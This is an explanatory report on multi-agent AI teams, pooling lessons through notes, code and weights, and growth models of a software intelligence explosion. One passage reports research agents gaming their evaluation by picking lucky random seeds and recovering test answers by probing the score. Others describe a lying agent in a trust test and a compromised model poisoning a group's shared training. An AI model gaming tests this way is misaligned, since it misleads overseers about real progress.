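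Anchan and Sen considered what happens as an agent's own work accumulates. In their model, a single agent pays an "attention tax", because it makes more mistakes as its context grows. A team pays a "handoff tax", because information gets lost when one agent briefs the next. If mistakes rise steadily with length, giving each step to a new agent is better once the number of steps, *L*, satisfies

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

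Here *k* is the number of tokens that each step adds, *s* is the length of the briefing note, and *λ* is the extra risk of failure per token of context. The loss at each handoff, *h*, is also measured as risk of failure. These risks are roughly probabilities when they are small. For an agent checking a ledger, suppose *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02. The threshold is then 21.5, so the team does better with 22 or more transactions. With these numbers, it does better still if each agent handles four or five transactions, because there are fewer handoffs. If *λ* is zero, a team never does better than one agent, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

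Anchan and Sen tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to keep a running balance. Some transactions reversed earlier ones but gave only their numbers, so the agent had to remember the amounts. A single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then passed a note to a new agent. Using only measurements of the single agent and of handoffs, the researchers predicted that the team would beat the single agent on tasks of about 10 transactions or more.

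| Transactions | One agent's final balance correct | Team's final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Both sides had the same token limit for each transaction, but the team's notes did not count towards it. With 20 transactions, the team wrote about twice as much text as the single agent. With 100, both wrote about the same amount and the team read only a tenth as much, so that result favours the team even with an equal token budget. Every ledger was longer than the predicted threshold, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent wins on short ones.

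The gain comes from starting with a fresh context, which doesn't require a second agent. One agent could write itself a note, clear its context and carry on. Anchan and Sen make a similar point about tasks with several branches, where one agent can reset its context between branches.

### A million steps without an error

A team can avoid most of the losses from handing work between agents if each agent passes on everything the next one needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models working alone could usually solve it with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate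 fell to zero.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, used new agents for every move, each running a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. Several agents attempted each move until one answer led by three votes. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were signs of confusion and tended to contain the same mistakes. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

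If each answer is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of completing *s* steps is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

An agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps has practically no chance of getting a million steps in a row right. If each step is instead decided by a three-vote lead, the chance is about 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. This assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

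The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, a short list of positions describes the puzzle's full state, and every step is easy. A short computer program could also solve it. Most long projects don't come divided into tiny steps, and the experiment did not test whether agents could work out such steps themselves.

### Too much material or too little time

When the material is too long for one model's context, a single agent has to read it in parts and rely on its own notes. Those notes lose information, as messages between agents do, so the data processing inequality no longer gives the single agent an advantage.

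A team can also finish sooner because its agents can work in parallel. It may use almost the same number of tokens as one agent, so a comparison based only on tokens leaves out the time saved. PACE therefore counts delay as a separate resource. Parallel work helps much less when each step depends on the one before.

### Which tasks suit a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison across tasks. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows average success rates for one agent and for the best of four team designs.

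| Task | One agent | Best team | How the best team worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | A coordinator directed the others |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Agents discussed directly |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Agents discussed directly |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | A coordinator plus direct discussion |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Agents worked separately |
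| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | A coordinator plus direct discussion |

Choosing the best team design after seeing the results overstates how well teams perform. Across all designs and tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent on average, with results ranging from 81% better to 70% worse.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third business operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Even agents that never communicated did 57% better than one agent, so much of the gain came from examining more material. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide because each action depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see,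 while only the third did any necessary work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total number of steps, but the teams used between 58% and 515% more tokens. The teams' gain in financial analysis might therefore be smaller with equal tokens. In Minecraft, the teams failed even with the extra tokens.

They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, except on office tasks. The statistical model behind this threshold explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, though it identified the best design in 87% of those cases.

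A team's success can also depend heavily on who divides the work, and a task can be too hard even for a team. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task of tracking many investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts divided the work by investor and had separate agents extract the figures and do the calculations. GPT-5 scored 96.5 this way, compared with 57.0 for a vote over repeated attempts, and the cost rose only from $478 to $555. The older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do the separate parts reliably either. Six systems that design teams automatically gained at most 6.6 points on this task, at about two to five times the cost.

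The evidence favours teams for long tasks that split into parts which one agent can usually do correctly, especially if a short note can hold everything the next agent needs. Reliable outside checks also help, because they can stop a persuasive mistake from spreading. Teams are also useful when speed matters more than cost or when different agents hold private information, although models often pool such information badly. In PACE's hidden-profile test, debate scored 18.2% and voting with nearly the same budget scored 1.0%, but one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. A single agent is usually better for a short question whose material fits comfortably in one context, and any spare budget is better used for longer thinking or a vote over independent answers.

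## Can what a group works out become a lasting gain?

To turn pooling into a self-improvement loop, the agents or their developers have to store what the group worked out. Each agent then starts the next task more capable, which should make the group more capable too.

This cycle fails at once if the group does no better than its members, as often happens on hidden-profile tasks. This may be becoming less common. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly on such tasks about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups built on other Claude models.

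The cycle can also run out of differences to pool. Suppose three agents each know ten facts that the others lack. After one full exchange, each agent knows all 30, and a second exchange adds nothing. To keep gaining, the agents must gather new experience between rounds, or still differ in how they reason about the same facts.

### Notes, code and weights

Groups can store what they learn in three main places.

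| Store | What it keeps | What it loses | How to remove a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills | Explanations, evidence and the conditions in which a lesson applies | Anything nobody wrote down | Delete or correct the note |
| Code | A procedure that works the same way each time | Often the reason for it | Undo the change and repair whatever depends on it |
| Weights | Skills that are hard to put into words | The source of each lesson, and sometimes other skills | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |

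Notes are the easiest to check, but an agent has to find and read them, which uses up its context. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that when the company kept its guidance for coding agents in one big file, the file crowded out the task and the relevant documents. It also filled with stale rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones, so OpenAI turned the file into a table of contents.

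A lesson stored in a model's weights takes up no context, but training can't add one without affecting the model's other abilities. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores usually fell even though medicine and programming scores improved on average.

### Shared notes in a law firm

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system at Alibaba that stores what it learns only as instructions, skills and memories, while the model and the harness stay fixed. They tested it on questions about a fictional law firm with 9,288 files. An answer passes only if it meets every marking criterion.

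The agents first read the firm's files and write a guide to them. A lead learner then divides 150 practice tasks by topic among several other learners, all copies of the same model. Each learner sends out agents to attempt its tasks, works out why some failed and edits its own copy of the notes. It keeps only edits that fix failures without breaking tasks that had passed. The lead learner merges the copies, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, and retests a sample of tasks to check that the merge hasn't undone the gains.

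One question was which of the firm's signed mergers or acquisitions was the latest with a "no-shop" covenant, a promise not to seek other buyers. Without the notes, an agent accepted only a clause with that exact heading and named the wrong deal. With the notes, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it restricted, and found a later deal that qualified.

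Zhu and colleagues also ran a single learner on all 150 practice tasks. The table shows the share of 100 held-out tasks that passed after each round.

| Model and method | No learning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, several learners | 30% | 48% | 55% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one learner | 30% | 39% | 37% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
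| Qwen3.8-Flash, several learners | 35% | 46% | 43% | 46% | 39% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, one learner | 35% | 32% | 35% | 30% | 28% | 37% |

The headline results, 55% for DeepSeek and 46% for Qwen, are the best test scores in their rows. Choosing the round by its score on the practice tasks would lower DeepSeek's result to 48% and leave Qwen's at 46%. Averaged over all five rounds, several learners beat a single learner by about 9 points with DeepSeek and 10 with Qwen, so the advantage doesn't depend on the choice of round. It might depend partly on computing power, since several learners may have used more.

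Most of the gain came in the first round, when the lead learner merged the notes, and it did not grow reliably after that. With only 100 test tasks, chance could explain much of the change in scores between later rounds. In those rounds, the merged notes also seem to have been revised using the full set of practice tasks, without dividing it again. If so, the experiment shows that one round of pooling can produce a lasting gain, but it doesn't test whether repeated pooling would increase it.

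### Agents that share their code changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own history, so a useful tool that appears in one branch of the family tree can't spread to another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from one another as well. In each round, the system picks two parent agents and puts their past code changes, a failed attempt by each, and the logs of those attempts into a shared pool. Each parent reads the whole pool and writes an improved version of its own code.

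The rule for choosing parents tries to keep the agents different. It ranks them by

score × √novelty

where novelty is how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs, on average, from those of the four agents most like it. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.16, while another solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.36. Their ranks are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the weaker but more unusual agent comes first.

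Weng and colleagues compared this method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the group method scored 71.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 56.7%. On Polyglot, they scored 88.3% and 68.3%. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the change of model explains part of each system's improvement but not the gap between them. Each full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000, and Weng and colleagues gave no margin of error for the headline scores.

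The history of individual tools suggests that sharing was a cause of the gap. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that had driven improvement. The best agent from the group method had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent from the comparison system had five. Other agents in that system had discovered the missing four, but the best agent wasn't descended from them.

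Sharing also led the best agents to draw on nearly the same earlier agents. The top agent from the group method drew on 17 earlier agents, and the top five together drew on only 18. In the comparison system, the top agent drew on 9 and the top five on 16. Preferring unusual parents may slow this convergence, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

### Training each model on the group's answers

Distillation is the most direct way to put a group's work into its members' weights. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three models produce joint answers. The models debated in one version, and in another a router sent each question to the model it predicted would answer best. The researchers then trained each model on the joint answers, and the improved models formed the next group. They ran up to three rounds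 and kept the result that scored best on a separate set of questions.

Across 15 benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 8.0% for the individual models and 14.9% for the groups. With routing and debate, the gains were about 20% for three specialist copies of one model, each given different further training, and 10% for three general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues take this difference as a sign that complementary strengths help.

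Pooling may not account for all of the improvement, though. On grade-school mathematics, the specialists' router initially scored 79.6%, below the models' average of 82.4%, yet the models averaged 90.4% after training on the group's answers. Because the group was at first less accurate than the average model, some of the gain probably came from practice on that kind of question. Training each model only on its own answers would show how much the group added.

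The specialists also became much more alike. On one set of hard reasoning tasks, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 7.1 points to 0.4 after they trained on the router's answers. Feng and colleagues tried to preserve their differences by training each model on equal parts group answers, the best member's answers and its own answers. This raised performance by almost 5% over group answers alone, but the standard deviation was still only 0.5. The general-purpose models, which came from different developers or had different training histories, stayed more varied. On a mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation between their scores fell only from 10.2 points to 9.7.

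Models with equal scores can get different questions right. Feng and colleagues found an increase over three rounds in the number of problems that the group could solve but no member could solve alone. So some useful differences between the models survived, but three rounds are too few to show whether they would last.

### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic tried a larger version of sharing on a real research question, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

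(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the strong model recovered three quarters (0.75) of the gap between *W* and *C*.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each on its own machine. They posted findings to a forum, shared code, and sent predictions to a server that returned scores. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, with small Qwen models as teacher and pupil. One of the simpler methods the agents found trained the pupil first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. It recovered 0.68 of the gap.

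The agents' best method recovered 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The agents worked for five days, or 800 combined hours, and cost about $18,000. They had unlimited access to scores on the test data, so 0.97 isn't a true held-out result.

Tests on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse.

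The result has not carried over to a production model. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original tests. They suspect the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they tested only one idea. Still, the agents left behind methods and code but did not make any Claude model measurably better, so the project did not complete a self-improvement loop.

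The starting instructions made a big difference. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal activity or reweighting the data. When nine agents had the forum but no such suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly forms of self-training, and made much less progress.

In early trials, agents also did best when they had a copy of one another's findings on their own machines, because they could browse and come across useful results by chance. When they used a search tool instead, they typed in keywords and found only what they already knew to look for.

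Both teams of nine could share findings, so the project doesn't show how much sharing contributed. Anthropic later compared agents with and without sharing more closely, in searches for security flaws in software. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts that both searched, the team and the separate agents found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods complemented each other.

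### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The largest team of agents so far solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

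OpenAI has outlined how results spread between agents. Agents could message others in their own group, and different groups worked on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some trying to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others that they don't. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI added that result to the prompts of the Navier–Stokes agents and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. Later, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received some of these prompts.

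Groups therefore shared information through a central summary, and people decided when to use it. OpenAI has said much less about how thousands of agents within one group kept track of one another's messages.

The proof shows that a team this large can work, but not that the size was necessary. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave the team approach less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because of the expense. OpenAI also moved the agents to a version of the model with further training during the work.

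OpenAI is also trying to make collaboration a lasting skill. Brown said the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to work toward goals together. This stores habits of collaboration in the weights, so any later group can use them.

Credit for the proof is in dispute. OpenAI started on it after hearing rumours about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had used several companies' models to solve closely related problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took the same unusual approach and offered a joint announcement that would have left Alpöge out as an author. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It thinks anonymised data from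 their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can easily trace information in a model's weights back to its source. Both teams relied heavily on published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

### One agent's mistake can become everyone's

A shared store spreads errors as easily as discoveries. If one agent writes down a wrong lesson and the others adopt it without checking, they all make the same mistake, so they can't catch it by voting.

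Some of Wen and colleagues' agents showed how a bad result might enter such a store. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting settings, picked the one that scored best by luck and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the right answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they hadn't predicted any of it. A forum post about a lucky or dishonest method can look like a post about a good one, especially if both methods scored highly.

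Agents also believe one another too readily. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Shared memory could make false claims harder to catch, because agents that had copied one from the same note would seem to confirm it.

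Storing a group's gains in model weights also carries a risk of deliberate attack. Feng and colleagues warn that if different people contribute models to a group, one malicious or compromised model could harm the others, because every member trains on the group's answers. To undo the harm, a developer would have to retrain the models or go back to earlier versions, which is harder than deleting a bad note.

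Sharing can also speed up repairs. Weng and colleagues deliberately put a bug into an agent's code and paired it with a healthy agent. The faulty agent fixed itself in 1.4 rounds on average over five trials, compared with 5 rounds when it worked alone. They did not measure whether the fault could spread to the healthy agent.

Careful checking helps most when the store is made of text. Each entry in Recursa's guide to the firm's files links to its source and is marked with how certain it is and where it applies. The system also retests tasks before it accepts a change. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bad data and flaws in the model can still spread through the learning process. When a model makes a mistake, a copy of that model may well miss it when checking.

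Loss of variety is harder to test for, because a group can keep improving while its members become more alike. Copies of one model have little variety to begin with. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared game, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. When it asked another group to make something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

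Giving agents different starting directions can restore some variety, as it did for Wen and colleagues' nine agents, and so can giving each agent different tasks. Using different models may be more reliable. When Wang and colleagues compared the training data that agents had chosen, two runs of the same agent shared 24% of their combined datasets, while runs of different agents shared only 7%. Agents' preferences for data come from their weights and harnesses, so sharing notes might leave those preferences largely intact, but training every model on the group's answers could gradually erase them.

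## How fast could the loop run if AI did all the research?

No company has handed all of its AI research to AI, so researchers can only estimate how fast the loop would run without people. They do this with a model that economists use for technological progress in general. Most of them ask whether better software alone would keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. They leave out new chips because factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost at once.

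### The growth model

Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and harnesses. Software efficiency, *A*, is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same skill.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains the loop with a toy example. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easy discoveries have been made by then, so the next doubling takes more papers. The two researchers need a month and a half if it takes three papers, or three months if it takes six. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the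 last, and slows down if it takes more.

The full model expresses this as

growth rate of *A* = *a* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *R* is research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It therefore rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*.

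Researchers usually report the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

In the simplest version, *λ* is 1 and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.25, that is about 87%. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. The next takes 2.6 months and the one after that 2.3, and all the doublings together take

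3 + 3 × 0.87 + 3 × 0.87² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 23 months

The table shows how many doublings have happened by then for three values of *r*, each starting with a three-month doubling.

| Time since the start | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 18 months | 4.4 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 22 months | 5.0 | 7.3 | 22 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first six months. By month 22, efficiency has risen about 4 million-fold in the fastest case and 32-fold in the slowest. A month later, efficiency reaches infinity in the model with *r* at 1.25. No real system can do this, so physical limits must end the acceleration before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the model could still correctly predict a very large rise in capability before it fails.

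Progress can start fast even if *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling of efficiency takes one month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year.

### Where estimates of *r* come from

Nobody can measure *r* for AI researchers yet, so most estimates are based on human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an *r* of 1.07, which is barely enough to sustain acceleration. The table compares this with some earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected.

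| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, training only | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Three of the four ranges include values above and below 1. The range for training language models lies entirely above 1, but training efficiency is an awkward measure here because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one uses while working. More efficient training helps only if the company uses the computing power it saves to train a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is equivalent to.

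Estimates of software progress also vary widely. Much of the earlier work assumed that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter puts the figure nearer tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a twofold yearly gain would make *r* about 0.8, a threefold gain 1.3 and a tenfold gain 2.7. Whether the loop would accelerate therefore depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which researchers know only very roughly.

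Research effort is no easier to measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that some estimates count the people who publish papers in one field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread to it, but a broader count would include many who contributed nothing. Either count can distort *r* if the groups grew at different rates.

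Some of the numbers also include large adjustments based on judgement. Forethought started from figures like those for image recognition and multiplied them by perhaps up to two for improvements made after the main training run, and plausibly by two again for new capabilities. This gave an *r* of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lack the growing supply that past researchers had for experiments.

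The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says better data could change this estimate.

### From *r* to a forecast

Full automation would probably bring a jump in speed before any acceleration began. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models generated about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that an AI able to match an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, but the first such systems might need to think for a very long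 time to match a few minutes of an expert's work.

Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if *r* stayed near its historical level. They use averages from three areas of AI research (*λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01) and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

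This result also depends on *λ*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but in most versions of the model, crowding keeps *λ* at 1 or below. With the same *r* but *λ* at 1, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds a ceiling. The simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times, drawing the main inputs at random from these ranges:

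| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress on the first day | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limit | A million-fold to 10 million billion-fold | – |

The simulation lowers *r* by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. A run can therefore accelerate for a while and then slow to a stop.

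The loop produced at least three years of progress within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years in about 20%. In about 40% of runs, it produced three years of progress within four months. A "year of progress" means a year of recent AI progress from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of that, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

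The distance to the limit matters as much as *r* in the extreme cases. At the bottom of the assumed range, software can improve only a million-fold, which corresponds to about six years of overall progress, so no value of *r* could produce ten years of progress. The distance is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much less efficiently AI learns than people do, then guess how far it could surpass them. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), their colleague James Tillman doubts one way of making that guess, which has the odd implication that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

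The figure for the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five researchers. They thought so much extra labour would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the average came to 14.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that guesswork strongly influences its results. They put little faith in the exact percentages, but they defend the rougher conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

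### When research runs short of computing power

AI research relies heavily on experiments, which run on chips. A million AIs doing research on the chips that a few thousand people now use might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how well more thinking can replace research compute, the computing power available for experiments and training runs.

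Economists often represent two inputs that substitute imperfectly with this formula:

*Y* = (½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so more labour always raises the pace. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/*ρ*) while *K* stays at 1. If *ρ* is −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers the company adds and however clever they are.

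| Research labour | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

The formula gives only the pace at one moment. Improvements also keep getting harder to find, so once labour stops helping, progress slows.

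Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, examines which values of *ρ* are plausible. A study of American manufacturing implies about −0.4 for labour and machinery, which would cap AI progress at less than 6 times today's pace. Estimates across the economics literature run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research and concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't block an explosion at the start, but could once efficiency had risen a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The table suggests that the exact value within Davidson's range would matter fairly early, though, because at 1,000 times today's labour the pace is already three times higher with *ρ* at 0 than at −0.2.

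Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets *ρ* to 0, so it has no such cap. But research compute still matters, because labour is only one of two inputs, and increasing it alone brings smaller returns. If labour and compute have equal weights, an *r* of 1.4 for research as a whole becomes 0.7 for labour alone. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the *r* for labour falls below 0.5. A loop that would accelerate if research compute grew can therefore slow down if compute stays fixed.

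### What the companies' spending shows

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure of substitution between labour and compute, *σ*, equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *σ* is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute without limit, and if it is below 1, labour can do so only up to a point.

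The method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs replace each other easily, companies should respond by using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* × ln(*w*/*c*)

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and *σ* is 0.5, compute per researcher rises about threefold. If *σ* is 2, it rises a hundredfold.

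The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, so by this measure AI companies substitute compute for labour very readily. At that value, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

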